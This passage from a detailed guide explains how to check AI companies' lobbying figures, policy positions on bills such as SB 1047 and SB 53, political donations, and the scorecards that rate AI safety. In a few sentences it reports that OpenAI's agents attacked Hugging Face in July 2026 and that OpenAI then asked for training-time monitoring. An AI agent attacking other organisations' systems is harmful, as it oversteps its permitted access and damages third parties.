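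Trade associations cause another kind of double counting. A company must ask each association it belongs to what share of its dues pays for lobbying, and must include that share in its own total. The association then reports the same lobbying. Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, found that 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026. If everyone followed the guidance, that total counts the lobbying share of the companies' dues twice. Issue One also raised its total by $740,000 after a further filing, so a checker should record the date they took a figure from the database.

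Other totals are too low. Congress.wiki lists $240,000 for Anthropic across four filings, the latest from January 2026, but Anthropic reported $1.01 million for the third quarter of 2025 alone. The site lists only one outside firm, so it probably missed Anthropic's own reports. The official database has a separate client record for each registrant, and the company appears as "Anthropic" in some records and "Anthropic, PBC" in others.

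Subsidiaries can also file separately. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, lists Alphabet at $4.1 million for the first quarter of 2026. Google's total for the first half of the year was about $6.5 million. It reported $3.57 million for the second quarter, which leaves about $2.9 million for the first. Tech Oversight's higher figure may include Alphabet's other companies or its outside lobbying firms.

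To get a usable total, a checker should:

1. Find the reports in which the company is both registrant and client, searching under every version of its name.
2. Use the latest amendment for each quarter.
3. Add the quarters, leaving out the reports of outside firms and trade associations.
4. Add a firm's reports only for quarters in which the company filed none of its own.
5. List any subsidiaries that file separately, and say whether the total includes them.

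### Rounding and accounting methods

Filers round any amount of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000. This hardly matters for Meta, but a firm that earns $5,700 from a client reports $10,000. News reports often round again, which can distort growth rates. Shopifreaks calculates that Anthropic's spending rose 344% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $360,000 to $1.6 million. Anthropic reported $1.56 million, which makes the increase 333%.

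The amounts are also estimates, which the law requires companies to make in good faith. The guidance lets companies choose their method. One might ask its staff what share of their time they spent on lobbying, while another might report the whole budget of its Washington office plus any lobbying costs paid elsewhere. Two companies that do the same amount of lobbying can therefore report different totals without either doing anything wrong.

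The choice of accounting method can make a larger difference. Method A uses the definitions in the lobbying law. Method B, for charities, and Method C, for businesses and trade associations, use definitions from tax law. The tax definitions include state lobbying and grassroots campaigns, which urge the public to contact officials, but they cover fewer executive branch officials. A filer that uses Method B or C cannot subtract state and grassroots spending from the total it reports.

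Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying Congress and $2 million fighting a bill in California. Under Method A it reports $1 million, but under Method C it could report $3 million. A company that chooses B or C must use it for the whole calendar year but can change the next year. The checker should see which method box is ticked on each report before comparing the company's spending with another company's or with its own in earlier periods.

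### Why the total can't be divided by issue

Each LD-2 report gives one amount for everything the filer lobbied on that quarter. Congress.wiki splits that amount evenly among the issues in the filing. Anthropic reported $1.97 million for the second quarter of 2026, and Axios mentions six subjects, so an even split would assign about $330,000 to AI safety standards. The real figure could be a few thousand dollars or most of the total. The report shows only that Anthropic spent no more than $1.97 million on the subject.

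The same caution applies to estimates for the whole industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI. Filers don't report spending by subject, so such an estimate depends on how the analyst treats contracts that cover both AI and other issues. If the analyst counts the full fee for every contract that mentions AI, the estimate will rise whenever lobbyists add AI to a list of existing issues, even if spending doesn't change.

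An outside firm's report is sometimes more precise. If the firm lists only one bill for a company, its whole fee went to lobbying on that bill, so the company spent at least that much on it. The fee still shouldn't be added to the company's total.

### What the companies reported in 2025 and 2026

| Company | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
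| Meta | $8.0 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1.02 million | $1.20 million |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in lobbying spending during this period. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that both companies set records in the first quarter of 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that they did so again in the second. Anthropic's growth is striking partly because it started so low. LegiList, another tracking site, shows that the company reported $100,000 for the first quarter of 2024 and $720,000 for all of 2024. It then reported $3.1 million for 2025 and $3.53 million for the first half of 2026.

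Meta regularly tops these rankings, but its spending has hardly changed, falling from about $19.6 million in the first three quarters of 2025 to $19.0 million in the same period of 2026. It reported $8 million for the first quarter of 2025, $5.8 million for the second (Axios, 2025) and $5.8 million for the third (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

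Meta's lobbying spending was highest in the first quarter of both years and fell sharply in the second. Companies report dues in the quarter when they pay them, so annual payments to trade associations may explain part of this pattern. It is safer to compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

Meta reported spending $26.29 million on lobbying for all of 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon reported $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. Meta also lobbies on child safety, online privacy, digital trade and radio spectrum allocation, while nearly everything Anthropic lobbies on concerns AI, so these totals don't show that Meta spent more on AI policy than Anthropic did.

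### What the government's audit tested

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checks a random sample of lobbying reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), published on June 30, examined 101 of the 71,497 LD-2 reports from July 2024 to June 2025. The sample excluded reports that showed no activity or less than $5,000. The auditors interviewed the filers, asked for supporting documents, and searched for past government jobs that the lobbyists had not disclosed.

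| Part of the report | Estimated share with full documentation |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| General issue codes | 87% |
| Lobbying of the Senate | 84% |
| Lobbying of the House | 82% |
| Federal agencies lobbied | 81% |
| Names of lobbyists | 80% |

These estimates have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for agencies. The law doesn't require lobbyists to keep documents supporting their entries, so a missing document doesn't mean the entry was false. The amounts were the best-documented part, and only about 2% of reports with documented amounts differed from the documents by $10,000 or more.

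The reports were least reliable on lobbyists' past government jobs. GAO estimates that about 22% of reports may have failed to disclose these jobs properly, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Anyone checking whether a company's lobbyists used to work for a regulator should therefore also search the lobbyists' published biographies.

The audit provides little evidence of whether AI companies report all their lobbying. The sample included C3.AI, a software company, but none of the reports filed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google or Microsoft. More importantly, GAO started from submitted reports. It did not look for people who should have registered but hadn't, or test whether a report covered all the filer's lobbying. The published results also cover the general issue codes but not the descriptions of specific issues, which matter most for checking a company's claims about regulation.

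Enforcement is light. Congressional officials refer missing reports to the US attorney in Washington, who received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, filers had submitted the missing reports in about 46% of those cases. The law provides for heavy penalties, but the US attorney's office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025.

### Trade associations

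When a trade association lobbies, the LD-2 report names the association as the client, not its members. The association must identify a member only if that member pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and actively helps plan, supervise or control it. Paying dues, attending an annual meeting and answering occasional questions from the association's lobbyists don't count as active participation, but a seat on the board may count if lobbying is a large part of what the association does. Even when a member meets both conditions, the association can usually refer readers to a list of members on its website instead of naming the member in the report.

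A checker therefore has to start from the association, by finding its members and saving a dated copy of the list. Bloomberg Government, for example, names OpenAI and Apple among the partner companies of Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group. The checker then reads the association's own LD-2 reports for the same quarter as the company's statement.

Membership in an association is by itself weak evidence of a company's views, because an association with hundreds of members will sometimes take a position that one of them dislikes. The checker can accurately write that a company "belonged to a group that lobbied on the bill". To say that the company lobbied through the group, the checker needs evidence that the company helped direct the lobbying, such as a seat on the committee that sets the group's lobbying strategy.

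### State lobbying

Most of the AI safety laws now in force in the United States are state laws, and federal reports under Method A leave out state lobbying, which each state records separately. In California, companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with the secretary of state and list the bills they lobbied on. In New York, lobbyists report every two months to the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government.

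Definitions and thresholds differ between states, so a reader should check for overlap before adding state totals to federal ones, especially if the company uses Method C in its federal reports. Some state records are also better than the federal ones. Colorado, for example, requires lobbyists to disclose whether their client supports, opposes or is only monitoring a bill, information that an LD-2 report lacks.

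Federal lobbying reports that use Method A also leave out the cost of a company's ads urging voters to call their representatives, though the cost of planning the ad campaign may count as lobbying.

### Political donations

A company's donations can be far larger than its lobbying budget. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation, in two donations, the second of $20 million in late July 2026. The $40 million is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

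Registered lobbyists and their employers file a separate report on political contributions, the LD-203, twice a year. It covers donations to federal candidates, party committees and leadership PACs, which are funds that politicians use to support other candidates. It doesn't cover donations to super PACs, which can raise unlimited amounts to support or attack candidates as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the names of super PAC donors and the amounts they gave in its database.

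Four kinds of donation are easy to confuse:

| Who gives | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, through a company's PAC | AnthroPAC | FEC reports of the PAC |
| The company | Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action | FEC reports if the recipient is a super PAC; often nowhere if it is a nonprofit |
| An executive | Dario Amodei's $1 million to a super PAC | FEC reports, under the executive's name |
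| The company, to a state committee | Meta's funding of Meta California | State election filings |

Anthropic registered AnthroPAC in April 2026. The PAC gives directly to candidates from both parties, using voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a person each year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Its donations are not corporate money, though they reflect the choices of the people who run the PAC for the company. Amodei's donation, reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), was his own money and does not belong in Anthropic's total.

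The same distinction applies to OpenAI. Earle calls Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes many state AI rules, "OpenAI-linked". The link is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who has donated to it in his own name. A checker would need to find a company donation in the FEC records before writing that OpenAI funded the super PAC.

Earle describes Public First Action as a super PAC, but it began as a nonprofit that works alongside affiliated super PACs. Nonprofits of this kind generally don't have to name their donors. When one gives to a super PAC, FEC records list the nonprofit as the donor, so the checker needs other evidence to trace the money to a company.

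A checker should record a pledged donation as promised, not spent, until the recipient committee's reports show it. In 2025, for example, Issue One reported that Meta had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to Meta California and another new super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project.

FEC records have an advantage over LD-2 reports because a super PAC that spends money on a federal candidate must say whether the spending supports or opposes that candidate. In the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, while groups affiliated with Anthropic put about $10 million into backing him, and he lost. These filings are only indirect evidence of what a company wants from a particular bill, since a donor can back a candidate for many reasons.

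## Finding policy positions in dockets, letters and other filings

An LD-2 report may give a bill's number, but it doesn't show what position the company took on it. To learn that, a checker has to read the company's own statements to officials.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a "lobbying contact" does not include a written comment filed in a public proceeding, testimony to a congressional committee, or a reply to a Federal Register notice that goes to the official the notice names. A company could answer every federal request about AI in a year without mentioning those answers in its LD-2 reports. If its lobbyist later raises the same points in a private meeting with a senior political appointee, that conversation does count as a lobbying contact.

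### Comments on federal requests

Agencies announce requests for comment in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice gives a docket number, a deadline and the agency's questions. The checker can enter the docket number on Regulations.gov, where most agencies post comments, and search for the company. The most substantial comments are usually PDF attachments, so searching only the text typed into the web form would miss most of them.

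Comments may be spread across several government websites, and some are unpublished. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered comments from 40 federal dockets on AI. They downloaded some from the website of NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, and filed freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not published.

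Three requests are good places to start:

- *Open model weights, February 2024.* The National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked about the risks and benefits of publishing model weights and what policy should follow. Meta and OpenAI both responded. A footnote in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* gives the notice's Federal Register page and a link to the Chamber's own comment. Footnotes like this are often the quickest way to find a docket.
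- *The AI Action Plan, February 2025.* The White House received more than 10,000 comments, which are on NITRD's site. OpenAI and Google both asked for federal rules that would override state laws on AI.
- *Security of AI agents, January 2026.* The Center for AI Standards and Innovation closed this request in March, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The responses are therefore a dated record of what companies told the government about such risks before the attack.

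For newer dockets, the checker can search the Federal Register for "artificial intelligence" and sort the notices by date.

### Letters, court papers and securities filings

Companies post some of their letters to legislators on their own websites, and reporters and legislators publish others. In California, legislative committee staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing and usually list the registered supporters and opponents at the end. Digital Democracy, a database run by the news organization CalMatters, also records positions on California bills.

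CourtListener has a free archive of many federal court filings. The checker should search for the company both as a party and as an "amicus", an outsider who submits a brief. In December 2025, for example, xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A lawsuit is unusually clear evidence of opposition because the company has to specify what it wants the court to do. But a company that argues a law is unconstitutional might not oppose a differently written law with the same aim.

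Publicly traded companies file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose EDGAR database has a full-text search. The risk factors section of these reports often discusses AI regulation. Companies have to warn investors about laws that could hurt them, so a warning that a bill would raise costs isn't a statement of opposition. Proxy statements, which companies send out before shareholder meetings, can be more useful. If shareholders have proposed a report on the company's lobbying, the board usually explains in the proxy statement why it agrees or disagrees.

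### Coding a position

Four codes cover most statements about a bill.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The company asks officials to pass or sign this text, or endorses it | OpenAI on SB 1119, a California bill on children and companion chatbots, August 28, 2026 |
| Support if amended | The company says it would back the bill with certain changes | Anthropic's first position on SB 1047, 2024 |
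| Oppose | The company asks officials to reject the text, even if it would accept a different one | OpenAI on SB 1047, August 21, 2024 |
| Silent | The company has taken no public position on this bill in its own name | Google on AB 566, a California privacy bill, 2025 |

Each entry should also record who made the statement, when they made it, their exact words, and the date of the bill version then current. Some positions are easy to code. For example, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) has "SUPPORT" in its subject line. If the words fit none of the codes, the checker should quote them and leave the code blank.

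A company that is publicly silent on a bill may still be working against it. According to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025), Google took no public position on AB 566, a California bill that required browsers to let users opt out of data sharing automatically. But it emailed small-business owners, including one in Rhode Island, asking them to sign a petition against the bill under the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a group Google helps fund. The bill's author learned of the emails from a reporter. Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and had publicly stated a position on one.

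Google also reported paying the California Chamber of Commerce almost $100,000 for lobbying that year. The Chamber opposed AB 566, but the payment record doesn't link the money to any bill, and the Chamber's spokesperson declined to discuss the payments. A checker should therefore code Google as silent and record the emails and the Chamber's position separately.

### A precedent from climate policy

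InfluenceMap, a think tank in London, has compared companies' climate statements with their lobbying since 2015. It divides climate policy into questions, such as a company's position on carbon taxes or energy-efficiency standards. For each question, it looks for evidence in sources including the company's website, its responses to government consultations, its executives' statements and press reports. Analysts score each piece of evidence from −2 for opposition to +2 for support, using climate science and governments' proposals as the benchmark.

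InfluenceMap turns the weighted scores into a percentage for the company. It calculates a second score from the positions of the company's trade associations, giving more weight to closer ties, and combines the two into a grade from A+ to F. It also measures how actively the company engages, to distinguish companies that rarely comment from those that lobby constantly.

Companies don't always accept InfluenceMap's scores. When it reported on oil companies' lobbying in 2019, Shell rejected the report's premise and pointed to its support for the Paris climate agreement. That support does little to rebut the report, because InfluenceMap checks whether companies that endorse such goals also oppose the detailed rules for meeting them. Other objections are harder to answer. The method relies largely on public evidence, so a company that lobbies quietly may get a better grade than it deserves. A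 company can also lose points for opposing a badly designed rule. And its combined grade partly reflects its trade association's positions, which it may have argued against internally.

InfluenceMap's benchmark would be the hardest part of its method to copy for AI. Climate policy has an international scientific panel and agreed temperature goals, while people who study AI still disagree about whether laws like SB 53 do much good. Recording whether a company supported a particular text is therefore safer than grading how good its position was. InfluenceMap's separation of general statements, detailed positions and trade-group positions works just as well for AI.

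### Checking a paper against OpenAI's letter

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to test their largest models and take precautions against catastrophic harm. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) names prominent supporters and opponents of the bill and lists OpenAI as a supporter.

OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) is a letter to the bill's author, dated August 21, 2024, with a subject line ending in "OPPOSE". OpenAI wrote that it supported the intent behind some provisions but joined other labs in "respectfully opposing SB 1047", arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. A trade-press site hosts the copy cited here, so its authenticity needs checking. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) described the same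 letter on the day OpenAI sent it, and according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, OpenAI supplied the letter itself.

OpenAI's position was already public when Chun and colleagues published their paper, about two months after the letter. They may have confused the company with its staff, since their references include an article about AI employees who supported the bill. In the same list, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, appears as "Anthony Wiener", and Nancy Pelosi, a member of the House, appears as a senator. These mistakes are a good reason to check the other entries.

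The list also oversimplifies Anthropic's position by calling the company a supporter. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critical survey of the companies' positions, calls it neutral on the final bill. Both labels summarize a letter in which Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain. Anthropic leaned toward support without asking Newsom to sign, so it is better to quote the letter than to assign it a label.

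Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the bill's safety protocols, enforcement by the attorney general and new oversight board, but it objected to a state doing this work rather than to how any of it was designed.

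### Positions on SB 53 in 2025

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 before Newsom signed it (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended; no code for its later letter | Support, September 8, on the text of September 5 |
| Google | Oppose (registered as "Oppose Unless Amended") | Silent |
| Meta | No code (registered as "Concerns") | Silent until the Legislature passed it, then qualified praise |
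| OpenAI | Oppose, August 21 | Silent on the bill; asked on August 11 for another way to comply |

The dates matter because SB 53 changed a great deal that summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on July 16, lists none of these four companies as a supporter or opponent. At that hearing, Wiener agreed to add yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, but lawmakers had removed them by September 5. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, so its endorsement isn't evidence that it supported the audit requirement. It said that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. It was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

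OpenAI had written to Newsom while the audits were still in the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows no vote on the bill between July 16 and August 29. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant US agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and was already working with the federal testing center, so his proposal would have spared the company most of California's separate requirements. Lehane didn't name SB 53 or state support for or opposition to any bill.

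The survey of company positions codes OpenAI's letter as opposition and calls it deceitful. Opposition is a fair reading of the letter's likely effect, but OpenAI didn't state it. Coding the position as "silent" and quoting the request beside it keeps the fact separate from the interpretation. Lawmakers accepted a much narrower version of the request, allowing the state to designate federal rules that developers can follow for incident reporting.

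Quotations from this letter also need checking. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes this sentence to the letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". The letter doesn't contain that sentence, though Lehane made a similar point in it, asking the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could better bear. The quotation may come from a related document, such as the post in which OpenAI (2025) presented the letter a day later.

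Google and Meta took no position on SB 53 in their own names, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that represents both, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. So did the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Readers can compare their coalition's letter about the July 8 text with the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which covers the September 5 text.

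| What the coalition asked for in July | What the September text did |
|---|---|
| End the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers | Ended it; a state department makes recommendations to the Legislature instead |
| Let developers use existing model cards as transparency reports | Allowed it |
| Stop defining contractors as "employees" in the whistleblower rules, perhaps by covering both groups under another term | Went further, removing contractors from the protections |
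| Ban only intentional or reckless false statements | Went partway, exempting reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Focus on a model's risk, not the developer's size | Kept a computing threshold and added one for revenue, set at $500 million |

This is fairly strong evidence that industry opposition changed the bill, because the committee wrote that the narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns. It doesn't show which member of the coalition wanted which change. Supporters also shaped the text. When the committee proposed a $100 million revenue threshold in July, it noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal.

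### OpenAI's request of August 2026

On August 21, 2026, exactly two years after its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

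The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without triggering California's reporting rules. One reason may be that the definition of a critical safety incident was narrowed in 2025. In the July 2025 text, a loss of control over a model counted if it caused death, injury or damage to property. By September, only death or bodily injury counted. The attack came much closer to meeting the earlier definition, though it is uncertain whether it would have met it.

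OpenAI may have learned from the attack. The timing of its request fits, and the wording describes almost exactly what the agents did. On July 15, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed the elements he thought state laws should share: published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond them and did not mention monitoring models in training. Five weeks later, OpenAI asked for that monitoring. It had already begun to do this itself, as it describes expanded monitoring of its models during training and evaluation. But a company that wanted to repair its reputation might have written the same post.

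OpenAI may also have wanted an advantage over its rivals. Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new monitoring rules could form a "moat" because smaller developers would struggle to pay for them. Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, added that the protections might still be needed. His argument is weaker if the new duties apply only to large developers, as SB 53's strictest duties do now, because the cost would then fall mainly on companies such as Google, Anthropic and Meta, which can afford it. OpenAI would still benefit. It says its own safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would impose similar costs on competitors that have not yet accepted them. OpenAI could have this motive and still sincerely believe that the safeguards are necessary.

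OpenAI says it wants one standard. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts a national one. That goal fits OpenAI's longer record well. The company argued for federal rules in 2024 and for recognition of federal and European frameworks in 2025, and after Newsom signed SB 53 it backed similar laws in New York and Illinois. But the goal explains the August request poorly. If California alone required monitoring during training, it would create the kind of difference between states that Lehane had warned about, at least until other states followed.

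The attack therefore best explains the content and timing of the request, and the wish for one standard explains why OpenAI had already accepted SB 53. The public record doesn't rule out a competitive motive. The Next Web reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request but found OpenAI's professed support for the law "a little funny" given its earlier conduct.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, when an amendment had little chance of passing. A checker can look at whether the company sends lawmakers draft wording in 2027, registers to lobby for it, and keeps supporting it if compliance costs rise. Those steps would be stronger evidence of its position than the request.

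### What research has found about comments and influence

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. In one version, information capture, companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that only they can produce. Tran and colleagues tested whether comments on AI showed this pattern. They collected 13,698 comments, dropped about three-quarters as too short, and after further exclusions analyzed the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

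For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. All types of commenter cited their own work, but a small group of organizations made more than half of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture.

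That result is useful, but it covers only what commenters cite. A company can describe its own systems in detail without citing anything. The researchers also excluded reports attached to comments, which might contain a company's technical evidence. The study can't show what companies tell officials in private.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more about demands for evidence than about too much of it. They argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by insisting on more research, and that similar demands could delay AI rules, including rules that would produce the missing evidence. They also found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations,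 but without naming them. A checker should therefore look up who wrote any research that a company cites in a comment.

Calls for evidence can delay regulation without preventing it. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis, then asked experts for a report. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a weaker law based on their recommendations.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should rely on general laws, such as those against fraud and negligence, because large technology companies will shape any rules written specifically for AI and use them to keep out competitors. Casper and colleagues would instead expect a dominant company to resist regulation. OpenAI's 2024 letter fits their expectation and its 2026 request could fit Dickinson's, so a company's support for or opposition to a bill is not reliable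 evidence of its motives.

Evidence on whether comments change federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yackee and others which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often rejected the comments they cited from well-resourced groups. To find out whether a company got what it asked for, a checker has to compare the proposed rule with the final one, as with the two versions of SB 53.

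## What published company scorecards measure

Checking even one claim against the record takes time, so people often cite a published score for the whole company instead. Four scorecards cover most of the companies discussed so far, and each rates something different.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of experts to grade nine companies on their safety practices in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by a team mostly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores how much 13 companies disclose about their main models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses language models to judge how fully public documents describe 50 models.

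| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Mamirov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Framework text | Company safety practices | Company disclosure | Model documents |
| Evidence | The frameworks alone, at face value | Public documents, benchmarks, press reports and a company survey, up to June 3, 2026 | Reports by seven companies; public material on the other six | Public pages that a search service finds |
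| Scorers | Four researchers | Seven outside experts | Two team members per score; companies can object | Three language models, by majority vote |
| Weights | 65 weighted criteria in four equal dimensions | 37 indicators, weighted at each expert's discretion, in six equal domains | 100 yes-or-no indicators, one point each | Fixed; 45% for safety evaluations and critical risks |
| Date | December 2025 | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
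| Headline result | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, median 18% | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C | IBM 95, average 41 | xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80% |

On December 2, 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still featured the July edition of the AI Safety Index. SaferAI also keeps ratings online and updated them in July 2026, so they are a better guide to its current view than the paper.

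### Promises, disclosure and conduct

| Company | Framework text | Safety grade | Disclosure, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 46 |
| Google | 20% | C | 41 |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 31 |
| xAI | 16% | F | 14 |

The scores of 34% and 46 out of 100 use different scales, so they can't be compared directly. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have managed serious risks for decades. A company that copied the best provision any rival had written for each criterion would still score only 54%, so 34% is better than it may first appear.

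Meta is slightly ahead of Google on its framework but behind on the other two measures. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes threat scenarios and monitoring after release in more detail, while Google's relies more on discretionary wording. They give "we may consider" less credit than "we will". The institute's panel also considered research and safety benchmarks, among other things. It gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C− for their frameworks. The gap was wider on current harms, where Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D−.

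The Future of Life Institute's own panel did the grading, but the Institute used SaferAI's indicators for the frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the near-tie is not independent confirmation.

A framework score measures promises, and companies don't always keep them. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it published Grok 4's model card six weeks after releasing the model. SaferAI's method doesn't account for that delay. It can also underrate a company that does more than it writes down. The method doesn't test whether promises are adequate either, so a company gets credit for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model.

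SaferAI's 34% score also applies only to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. It therefore can't be used to rate the current policy, and it doesn't show how openly Anthropic made the change, which Zhu's silent revision rate measures.

Two scorecards can disagree even when both measure disclosure. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI at about 80%, while the transparency index gives it 14 out of 100. There are at least three likely reasons:

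- *Different documents.* The transparency index covers Grok 3. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for the later Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses.
- *Different questions.* Those subjects carry a lot of weight in the Atlas, which gives only 15% to training data. The transparency index gives 34 of its 100 points to data, computing power and other inputs, about which xAI discloses very little.
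- *Different standards.* To get a point for reproducible evaluations in the transparency index, a company has to publish its code and prompts. In the Atlas, language models decide whether a topic's coverage is "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".

The third difference is a reason to trust the Atlas less. Mamirov and colleagues don't report comparing their scores with human ones, and they describe 23 subsections although their table lists 36. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* compared an AI agent with its human researchers on six companies. On average, the agent found more information than the humans for 13 indicators per company and less for 8, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to filter out. This suggests that automation is useful for finding documents but risky for grading them. Automated scoring is cheap, though, at less than $3 for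 all 50 models in the Atlas.

The Atlas may be more useful for showing which subjects developers neglect. Evaluations of deceptive behavior are worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points.

OpenAI came first in the study of the White House commitments but seventh in the transparency index, which also covers training data and computing power. OpenAI got at most 3 of the 34 points for such inputs.

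The AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring conduct, because its panel considers safety incidents, military work and how models behave on benchmarks. But the institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The panel also saw no evidence from after June 3, 2026, so OpenAI's C grade doesn't reflect the July attack on Hugging Face.

### How much the weights matter

SaferAI publishes a score for each of its four dimensions, so anyone can recalculate the totals. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analyzing them, 41% for treating them (its safeguards) and 49% for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. With equal weights:

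(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34%

Without governance:

(26 + 21 + 41) ÷ 3 = 29%

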